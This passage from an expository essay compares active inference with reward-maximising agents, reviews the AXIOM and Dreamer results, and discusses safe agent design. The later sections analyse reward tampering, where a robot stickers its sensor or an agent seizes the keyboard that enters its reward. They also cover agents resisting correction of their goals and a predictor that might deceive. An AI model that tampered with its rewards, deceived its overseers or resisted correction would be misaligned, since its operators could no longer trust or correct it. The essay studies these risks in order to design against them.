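All ten agents with hard intermediate goals succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Some agents with soft intermediate goals still failed occasionally after the seventeenth. At least six in ten agents without intermediate goals usually succeeded, but their success rate fell sharply at around the fiftieth episode before recovering. However, these agents learned more about the grid and found all six routes, so Torresan and colleagues think they might cope better if something blocked a route.

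The failures occur because the agent can favour a plan whose outcome it cannot predict over one that it knows will reach the goal. Suppose the preferred probability of being on the goal square is 0.92 and that of each of the other eight squares is 0.01, and the agent chooses the plan with the smallest total mismatch between prediction and preference over four steps. A plan known to reach the goal on the last step puts the agent on the wrong square for three steps, at 4.61 nats each, for a total of 13.9. If the agent cannot predict where another plan leads, and gives each square a probability of 1/9 at every step, the mismatch is only 1.91 nats a step, or 7.6 in total, so it chooses that plan.

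If the agent maximised expected utility with the same preferences, it would compare plans only by their average surprise under those preferences. The known route would still score 13.9 and the unknown plan would score 16.4, so the agent would take the known route. The difference arises because the mismatch also rewards spread in the agent's own predictions, which Torresan and colleagues describe as an implicit drive to explore. Hard intermediate goals remove the problem because the right plan then matches the preferences at every step.

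The agents without intermediate goals succeeded as often as they did partly because they scored each possible move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next, rather than just following the highest-scoring plan. In most of the plans that reached the goal, the next move was down or right, so the agents usually chose one of these moves even when a bad plan scored highest.

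The experiment included no reinforcement learning agents, so it can't show whether merging helps. It does show how much an agent's success can depend on how its preferences are written. Torresan and colleagues compare writing these preferences to designing a reward function. A soft goal resembles a reward that gives frequent feedback, a hard goal resembles one given only on success, and intermediate goals resemble the extra rewards designers add along the way. Using active inference therefore still requires most of the work of writing a reward function.

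### AXIOM and ten short games

*AXIOM* (2025), by researchers at the company VERSES and several universities, reports a larger test. The agent, also called AXIOM, learns simple video games from pixels. It assumes from the start that the screen shows objects, which usually move in simple ways and affect one another mainly when they are close together.

AXIOM groups the pixels into objects and sorts the objects into types by shape and colour. All the objects share a set of possible motions, such as falling or bouncing. AXIOM predicts an object's next motion, and whether there will be a reward, from the object's type, its nearest neighbour and the agent's action. When its existing components fit a new observation poorly, it adds another. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge components that make similar predictions. For example, after the ball has hit several places along the bottom of the screen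 and lost a point each time, AXIOM can learn that hitting the bottom edge anywhere loses a point.

The researchers compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learning agents. BBF is model-free, meaning it learns the value of actions without planning through a model of the game. DreamerV3 learns a model of the world and practices in it. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game, and the researchers ran each one ten times. Players gained a point for successes such as catching a fruit and lost one for failures such as hitting a car. The table gives average total scores for these agents and two reduced versions of AXIOM.

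| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information term | AXIOM without merging | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −87 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −67 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 165 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 141 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
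| Impact | 189 | 181 | 197 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −45 | −96 | −55 |
| Sum | 712 | 849 | 371 | 15 | 21 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games and tied with the better of them in two. Its lead was largest in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely around the screen collecting things. It did worse than both rivals in Cross and Drive, despite the claim in the paper's text that it was at least on a par in every game.

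With 100,000 steps, BBF did about as well in Hunt as AXIOM had with 10,000, but DreamerV3 still showed no measurable progress. In Gold, BBF and DreamerV3 both improved but levelled off below AXIOM. This suggests that AXIOM's advantage isn't only that it learns faster at the start, at least in these two games.

AXIOM's model was also much smaller, with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating the model took 18 milliseconds a step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM also planned before each move, which took up to 534 milliseconds. With planning at its slowest, 10,000 steps would take AXIOM about an hour and a half, compared with about 22 minutes for BBF.

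All the agents had the same number of steps, but AXIOM started with more knowledge of how the games work. The same researchers designed AXIOM and the games, in which plain coloured objects follow smooth paths and occasionally interact. AXIOM has assumptions like these built in, whereas the other agents had to learn them. The other agents also saw smaller images and ran mostly on their published settings. The comparison is a fair test of the paper's main claim, that good assumptions speed up learning, but it doesn't show whether a single objective helped.

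### What produced AXIOM's lead

The reduced versions are more informative because each differs from AXIOM in only one respect. Removing the information term raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so this is fairly good evidence that the term didn't help overall, but weaker evidence that it did much harm. The term did seem to help in Bounce, a version of Pong.

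The researchers explain that an agent new to a game can learn a lot by colliding with things, so the information term encourages it to do so several times, even when it loses a point each time. In Explode, where the player catches falling bombs, the term guided the agent only for the first few hundred steps. The researchers expect the term to matter more in games where rewards are harder to find. This seems plausible, given how badly agents without any such bonus did on the DeepSea grid.

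In Cross, where the player has to get across a busy road, the version without the information term had the best score of all because it stopped trying to cross. After a few collisions, it predicted that going onto the road would only lose points. Full AXIOM kept trying and lost 68 points on average. An agent that ignores the value of information can do well on a short test by avoiding the task, and the score alone isn't enough to detect this.

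Curiosity also depended on how the model grouped its experiences. Once AXIOM had merged its components, it treated every safe step forward in Cross as the same familiar event, so it learned more from hitting a new kind of car than from reaching a new part of the road. Without merging, it treated each position as new, which drew it towards the far side. The robot that chose between chargers had a similar problem, because the value of a trip changed when its designer described the same uncertainty differently.

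Merging affected the scores much more than the information term did. Without merging, the sum of the scores fell from 712 to 371, mostly because of drops in Gold and Hunt, where AXIOM has to apply what it learns in one part of the screen to the rest. When the researchers set the maximum distance at which two objects can interact, instead of letting AXIOM learn it, the sum rose to 935. However, they had to tune the distance for each game.

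In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, the researchers changed the shapes or colours of everything on the screen halfway through training. New shapes had little effect because AXIOM still recognised the objects as the old types. New colours led it to create new types and relearn how they behaved, so its score dropped for a while. The researchers could prevent most of this drop by having AXIOM identify objects by shape alone.

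Most of AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come from what its designers built into the model. Without the information term, AXIOM chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, as an ordinary model-based reinforcement learning agent would, and it did better overall than the full version. It still updates its model by minimising variational free energy, without gradient descent or a store of old frames, which may be one reason it learns so quickly. But these updates change the agent's beliefs, and a design that keeps goals separate from beliefs could use them too.

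AXIOM's designers also multiply the information term by 0.1. This is the kind of adjustable weight between exploration and reward that Sajid and colleagues said active inference does without. The designers say AXIOM's main limitation is that people engineered its assumptions, and they hope later versions will discover them from data. They don't claim that the current version can handle games as complex as Atari games or *Minecraft*.

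### How Dreamer divides the work

DreamerV3 keeps prediction and choice in separate components. Its world model encodes each frame as a compact state, then predicts the next state, the reward and whether the game will continue. A separate actor and critic train on sequences that the world model generates, but their training doesn't change the world model. Training the actor to score higher can therefore raise the model's reward predictions only by changing which parts of the game the model is trained on.

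The design doesn't completely separate beliefs from desires. Learning to predict rewards shapes the world model's internal states, so they are more likely to represent features of the screen that affect the score. But the reward predictor is trained to be accurate, so training doesn't favor predicting rewards that don't arrive. This makes the design safer than training a language model on approval, where the reward changes the predictions themselves.

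Dreamer and AXIOM handle perception more similarly than their descriptions suggest. Dreamer's world model learns by predicting its observations while limiting the KL divergence between its estimates of the state before and after seeing each frame, which is closely related to minimising variational free energy. The clearest differences are that AXIOM starts with objects while Dreamer starts with a general neural network, and that AXIOM compares plans before each move while Dreamer trains its actor in advance. A designer could change either feature without merging beliefs and desires.

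A stricter test would give a reward-maximising agent the same model, planner and information bonus as the active inference agent. None of the experiments above did this. AXIOM without the information term comes closest, since it keeps the model and planner. For planning, though, Wei's formula already implies that if the two agents gave information the same weight, they would rank every plan in the same order, and any difference in their scores would be due to chance.

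The merged objective could still have an advantage in how an agent runs, which de Vries emphasises. Engineers could test this by building two versions of a robot with the same model and goals, one as a single message-passing system and the other as separate modules. They could then cover a camera, shorten the deadlines or let the battery run down, and see which version performs better.

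## What merging or separating means for safe agent design

Even if the two versions of the robot performed equally well, their owner might prefer one. She may want to check and change what a robot is trying to do, and to be sure that it does the task instead of making its readings look good. People on both sides of the debate claim that their designs make this easier.

### Reading and changing an agent's goals

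*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) calls active inference a recipe for safe decision-making. A designer gives the agent a prediction model and a preference model, which together determine how it scores its plans. If two agents behave differently, their models must differ. The user can write the agent's goals into its model and look them up later.

An agent that represents its preferences separately has a goal people can point to, unlike a neural network trained end to end to turn camera images into movements. This advantage doesn't come from writing preferences as probabilities or scoring plans by expected free energy. An LQG controller has it too, because its target appears only in its cost function. *Active Inference*, the 2026 proposal for assessing agency in AI systems, also claims that active inference agents are unusually easy to explain,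 but its agents keep beliefs and desires separate.

Merging beliefs and desires in the sense of *same state* makes it harder to change a goal without also changing a belief. The thermostat with both precisions at 1 estimates the temperature at 20° when the reading is 18° and the target is 22°. If the householder lowers the target to 19°, the estimate falls to 18.5° even though the reading hasn't changed. An engineer who records only the estimates can't work out the target, because a reading of 16° and a target of 24° would also produce 20°.

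Da Costa and colleagues claim that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit prediction and preference models. This weakens their case for safety, because redescribing an opaque network without altering it doesn't make it any safer. Their derivation also treats the agent's average predictions as its preferences, as does the version that Kiefer cites, so a robot that often got stuck behind the sofa would count as having some preference for getting stuck there.

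A designer who builds the agent from two explicit models still has to understand the terms in them. Da Costa and colleagues say that the theory doesn't specify which representations highly intelligent behaviour requires, and they consider models that use deep neural networks a promising step. With such a model, the owner might read in the table of preferences that state 412 has a probability of 0.9 without knowing what state 412 is.

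They also argue that expected free energy leads to risk-averse decisions, which would matter for surgical robots. An outcome with a preferred probability of one in a million has a surprise of 13.8 nats, so each 1 per cent chance of it adds 0.138 nats to a plan's average surprise. But an agent that maximised expected utility would give the outcome the same weight if its designer assigned that outcome a utility of −13.8. Expected free energy doesn't make agents cautious in general, either. The cleaning robot with a preference of 0.9 accepted a 40 per cent chance of ending up uncharged to find out what was in a corridor.

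### Preferences learned from experience

Some designers let the agent learn its preferences by counting its observations, which is how Sajid and colleagues' agent learned to head for the hole on the frozen lake. The agents in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) multiply each new observation by a learning rate before adding it to the count.

Suppose the cleaning robot starts with a count of 9 for being charged and 1 for being uncharged, which gives a preference of 0.9. The charger then develops a fault, and half of the next 90 trips fail.

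| Learning rate | Preference for being charged | Advantage of being charged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.90 nats |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.16 nats |

The robot needs its battery as much as before, but with a learning rate of 1 it hardly prefers a full one. It will now leave its charger for almost any unexplored corridor.

The owner can see the drift by checking the numbers in the table, and she can reset them. Storing preferences separately therefore helps her notice the problem but doesn't prevent it. She could use counting more safely by steering the robot herself for a month while it counts the outcomes she brings about, and then setting the learning rate to 0. The counts would reflect her choices instead of the robot's luck.

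*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* describes another approach, in which the agent has a fixed preference for certain observations and learns which states produce them. The preference doesn't drift, but the agent can be wrong about how to satisfy it. If the robot mistakes the hall for the kitchen, it will credit the kitchen with charges it received in the hall. The agent's preference is also still for an observation, so it may find a way to produce that observation without doing its task.

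### Tampering with sensors and rewards

Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating how a reward is measured instead of pursuing what the reward is meant to encourage. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives a simple example, a grid world with a tile that lets the agent alter its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10¹⁶. Going to that tile is the best strategy for an agent that maximises the reward it receives.

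*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, either by rewriting the program that calculates the reward or by influencing the people who train it. It can instead change the information that the program receives, for example by covering a camera.

They call tampering an instrumental goal if the agent can tamper and would receive more reward by doing so. They look for such goals by drawing a diagram of what can affect what. If no causal chain runs from the agent's decisions through the sensor to its reward, the agent has no instrumental reason to interfere with the sensor, however capable it becomes. A chain in the diagram shows only that such a reason might exist.

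An active inference agent can have preferences about observations or states, and Nuijten and colleagues allow for both in their model. Suppose a light comes on whenever the cleaning robot is charged, and the known charger works nine times in ten. Instead of using the charger, the robot could put a sticker on its light sensor that makes the sensor always read "on". The table gives the expected free energy of each plan, where lower is better.

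| What the robot prefers, with a probability of 0.99 | Go to the charger | Use the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Reading "on" | 0.144 | 0.010 |
| Being charged | 0.144 | 4.605 |

The robot that prefers the reading uses the sticker, while the one that prefers the state goes to the charger. The ambiguity term doesn't discourage tampering, because a stuck sensor's readings are perfectly predictable even though the robot learns nothing from them.

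An agent that maximised reward would make the same choices. If the reward is 1 for reading "on", choosing the sticker yields 1 and choosing the charger yields 0.9 on average. If the reward is 1 for being charged, choosing the sticker yields 0. The choice depends on whether the goal concerns the reading or the battery, so merging beliefs and desires in the sense of expressing them in the same units makes no difference here.

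Expressing an agent's goals as probabilities, with higher probabilities for the observations it should prefer, could make extreme tampering less attractive. A thermostat designed this way to prefer readings near 22° would assign a very low probability to a reading of 10¹⁶, so it would avoid that reading, while the agent in *AIXIjs* would choose it over anything else. But the thermostat could still set its sensor to read exactly 22°, and a designer using a reward function could get the same protection by capping the reward.

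Preferring a state protects the robot only if it infers the state correctly. Suppose stickers have landed on its sensor by accident ten times, and each time it believed the reading and recorded that a sticker had led to a full battery. If it started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, it now gives a sticker an 11 in 12 chance of charging it, or 92 per cent. This is higher than the chance for the real charger, so the robot will start using stickers. A second source of evidence, such as the battery's voltage, could correct the mistake.

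Merging in the *same state* sense can remove the protection even when every sensor works. With the prior's precision at 9, the thermostat's estimate is 21.6° in a room at 18°. The thermostat still heats the room because its own rule compares the estimate with the reading. But if a designer connected that estimate to an ordinary controller, the controller would respond to a gap of 0.4° from the target instead of 4°. It would treat the goal as almost met because the goal had biased the estimate, much as motivated reasoning lets people feel that things are going well. An agent with preferences over inferred states therefore needs to infer those states in a way that its preferences can't influence.

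The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the remedies analysed by Everitt and colleagues work by removing the causal links that give an agent a reason to tamper. Some define the goal in terms of what the agent has already observed, and others in terms of hidden variables it must infer. To discourage changes to the reward function, a designer can have the agent judge every possible future by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the function to return high numbers.

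An active inference agent with a fixed table of preferences already scores its plans in this way. Learning preferences from counts restores the causal link between the robot's actions and its preferences, because its actions affect what it encounters, and what it encounters changes the table it will use to judge later outcomes. If the robot predicted this and scored distant outcomes by the later table, it could score well by making its preferences easier to satisfy. The robot that stopped in the hall and lowered its target to 8 per cent would be an extreme case.

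Designers can also try to keep the agent from controlling its reward signal, which *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* treats as the solution. But this barrier has to keep working as the agent becomes more capable, while an agent with no reason to tamper with its reward won't look for a way around it. Everitt and colleagues' remedies have a different weakness, because they assume that the agent pursues the objective its designer wrote, and a trained network may have learned to pursue something else.

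The agent may also be unsure what its reward measures. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent with two models of its reward. In one, the reward is whatever someone enters at a keyboard, and in the other, it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent can benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right.

Suppose ordinary work earns a reward of 1 a day under both models. Seizing the keyboard earns 10 a day if the keyboard model is right and 0 otherwise, and a failed attempt has no further consequences. If the agent gives the keyboard model a probability of only 2 per cent, seizing the keyboard is still worth trying when at least six days remain. Trying it lowers the expected reward by 0.8 on the first day and raises it by 0.18 on each later day.

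A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the least favourable model it considers plausible. Under that model, the experiment only loses a day's reward, so the agent keeps working. Minimising expected free energy pushes the agent towards the experiment, because this objective also gives credit for the roughly 0.1 nats of information the experiment would provide, even on the agent's last day, when it can't use the answer. In this respect, the merged objective makes tampering slightly more attractive than maximising reward alone would.

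### Goals and beliefs made from the same concepts

These remedies assume that the concepts in an agent's goals stay the same while it learns. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, questioned this in March 2025. He argued that expected utility theory treats goals and beliefs as totally separate, although real agents express both in the same concepts. When the concepts change, the goals change too, and the theory doesn't describe how.

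Suppose the cleaning robot's model has only two states for a room, clean and dirty, and its owner sets a preference of 0.9 for clean. The robot then learns to look under rugs, and divides "clean" into rooms with no dust and rooms with dust under the rug. It can learn from experience how common each is, but no evidence about rooms shows how to divide the 0.9 between them. If the robot gives each new state 0.45, it will consider sweeping dust under the rug as good as removing it.

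Ngo finds active inference attractive because it describes how an agent builds up beliefs and goals together. Expected utility theory can fairly be criticized for lacking such an account, but active inference doesn't solve the robot's problem. If nine in ten of the rooms the robot used to call clean had dust under the rug, and it divided its 0.9 for clean rooms in proportion, it would give 0.81 to rooms with hidden dust and 0.09 to rooms with none. It would again have based its preferences on what it usually encounters. De Vries hopes that engineers will eventually specify only high-level preferences, such as the states a cleaning robot should bring about, and leave the agent to learn the structure of its model. Such agents would often have to divide concepts, as the robot does here with clean rooms.

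Jeremy Gillen, who works on AI safety, replied that a safe design needs stable goals. Even if Ngo is right about how people's goals develop, a designer may have good reason to prevent the same thing in a machine, because she can't vouch for a robot if the meaning of its goal may change each time it learns something. *The alignment stability problem* makes the related point that the alignment of an AI that keeps learning after its release will in effect shift, even if the AI never deliberately changes its preferences.

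Gillen's requirement seems right for safety, but Ngo shows that freezing a number in a table doesn't meet it. The owner could instead write a goal that refers to something outside the robot's model, such as whatever she would count as clean. When the robot learned about rugs, it would ask her. Her answers would correct its beliefs about what she meant without changing its goal, so its beliefs and desires would stay separate even though both use the word "clean".

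Stable goals could also make an agent harder to correct. *Coalitional agency*, an earlier post by Ngo, draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that agents whose goals differ widely would each have reason to preserve their own. An agent that protected its goals from its own learning might also protect them from an owner trying to correct a mistake she had made. The owner needs the robot's goals to stay the same when it learns about rooms but change when she edits them.

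Ngo proposes treating an agent as a coalition of parts that have their own beliefs and goals. On his mentoring page, *Richard Ngo*, he criticises existing theories for poorly describing how agents model, merge with and threaten one another. Suppose two parts of the robot share ten hours, and one wants the kitchen cleaned while the other wants the hall cleaned. If each part values every hour spent on its room equally, and the robot maximises a weighted sum of those values with weights of 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.4 for the hall, the kitchen gets all ten hours. Ngo thinks the parts should instead bargain over a procedure for making decisions, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice.

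A weighted sum can divide the time sensibly if each extra hour in the same room is worth less than the last, so this example is only weak evidence against weighted sums. If the value of cleaning grows with the square root of the hours, the kitchen gets 6.9 hours and the hall 3.1. Ngo argues more convincingly that parts which can't verify one another's goals have an incentive to misreport them, since a weighted sum gives more to a part that exaggerates. This is a serious problem for agents trained by different developers. It seems less serious inside one robot, whose designer can write and inspect both goals.

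The proposal also brings back much of the separation that Ngo criticises. He suggests that the parts should settle predictions through a market, in which those that predict well gain influence, but should vote on values, because the world provides no feedback on whether a value was correct. One could then read the coalition's beliefs from the market's prices and its goals from the vote. Ngo presents this as a rough sketch, and an engineer could not yet test it.

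### Prediction without goals

A designer could also build a system that has beliefs but no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It generates causal theories to explain its data and uses them to work out how probable different answers to a question are. It has no lasting goals and can only calculate probabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes using it to speed up safety research and as a guardrail for other agents. The review also notes that most designs meant to be safe from the outset differ greatly from how developers train leading models.

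*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory in more detail. Its predictor learns from statements that record who said what. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company announces that its product is safe. The data record only that the company made the announcement, so the predictor has to infer whether the product is safe.

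Suppose 70 per cent of products are safe, and companies call all the safe products safe, along with 80 per cent of the unsafe ones. A model that imitated companies would call a product safe 94 per cent of the time. A predictor that used a company's announcement that its product is safe as evidence would raise its probability that the product is safe from 70 per cent to only 74 per cent. Training gives the predictor practice at such judgements only if "the product is safe" is included among the possible explanations of the announcement.

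Developers must also never train the predictor on the effects of its predictions. They can't reward it for answers that people liked, or choose between versions by what happened after release, though they can add those outcomes to the training data for a later predictor. This restriction removes the pressure in reward training that makes a chatbot's confidence a less reliable sign that its answers are true.

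It also prevents the predictor from choosing its own evidence, which is how Byrnes expects a capable AI's desires to affect its beliefs. But someone still has to choose which experiments to run. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could slant the data or the prior so that even an honest predictor steers its users towards harm, but they assume nobody has done so.

They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To bring about a harm that is hard to achieve, the predictor would have to make many errors that fit together, such as underestimating the same danger whenever someone asked about it. Under their assumptions, they prove that

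probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

To define R, they group randomly initialised predictors by fit to the training data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no measurements. R seems likely to be tiny, since a random network rarely does anything so well coordinated. C is harder to judge. Although training doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors, it favours those that understand scheming people well, and a network might be able to use that understanding to deceive.

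To make deception harder, the design has the predictor explain its reasoning in plain statements, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might still contain beliefs it can't express in words. They haven't yet provided an algorithm for turning ordinary text into the statements the predictor needs, so nobody can test the whole design.

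### Turning a predictor into an agent

Critics of this approach can object that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent by using its predictions to choose actions. A short program could list the cleaning robot's possible destinations, get the probability that each has the charger from the predictor, and send the robot to the most likely one. The combined system would maximise expected utility, with beliefs from the predictor and a desire from the program.

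Bengio and colleagues accept that people can use the predictor in this way. They want to put any agency a system needs in a "scaffold" of ordinary code that people can audit, and to use the predictor to check what the scaffold proposes. In an example from *AI Safety*, the scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. *AI Safety* also recommends controls that are partly independent of the predictor. This seems wise, because a predictor that underestimated a danger would approve the actions that led to it.

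This is a good answer to the worry that a powerful predictor must develop hidden goals of its own, but it doesn't address the risk that someone will give the predictor harmful goals. Bengio and colleagues' proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors.

Even a well-meaning user could get bad advice from an honest predictor by asking the wrong question. Given the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a gamble for 5, she might ask which option she will have chosen if she ends up with 5. A designer makes the same mistake by asking a sequence model for a high return. Bengio and colleagues' design allows questions about the effects of an action, but whoever writes the scaffold has to know to ask them.

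The guardrail also requires someone to make value judgements. It withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, which is a rise of 0.70 in log-odds, but release one that raised the chance from 40 to 50 per cent, which is a rise of only 0.41. A designer might reasonably want the opposite, and the predictor's probabilities don't determine which rule is better.

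Announcing a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 90 per cent chance of failing if the predictor announces 90 per cent, because customers will rush to withdraw their money, and a 5 per cent chance if the predictor announces 5 per cent. Both announcements would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one a system should make. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor works out the effects of each announcement, and the scaffold chooses between them using criteria that people can inspect. The scaffold should presumably choose 5 per cent, but only because people want the bank to survive.
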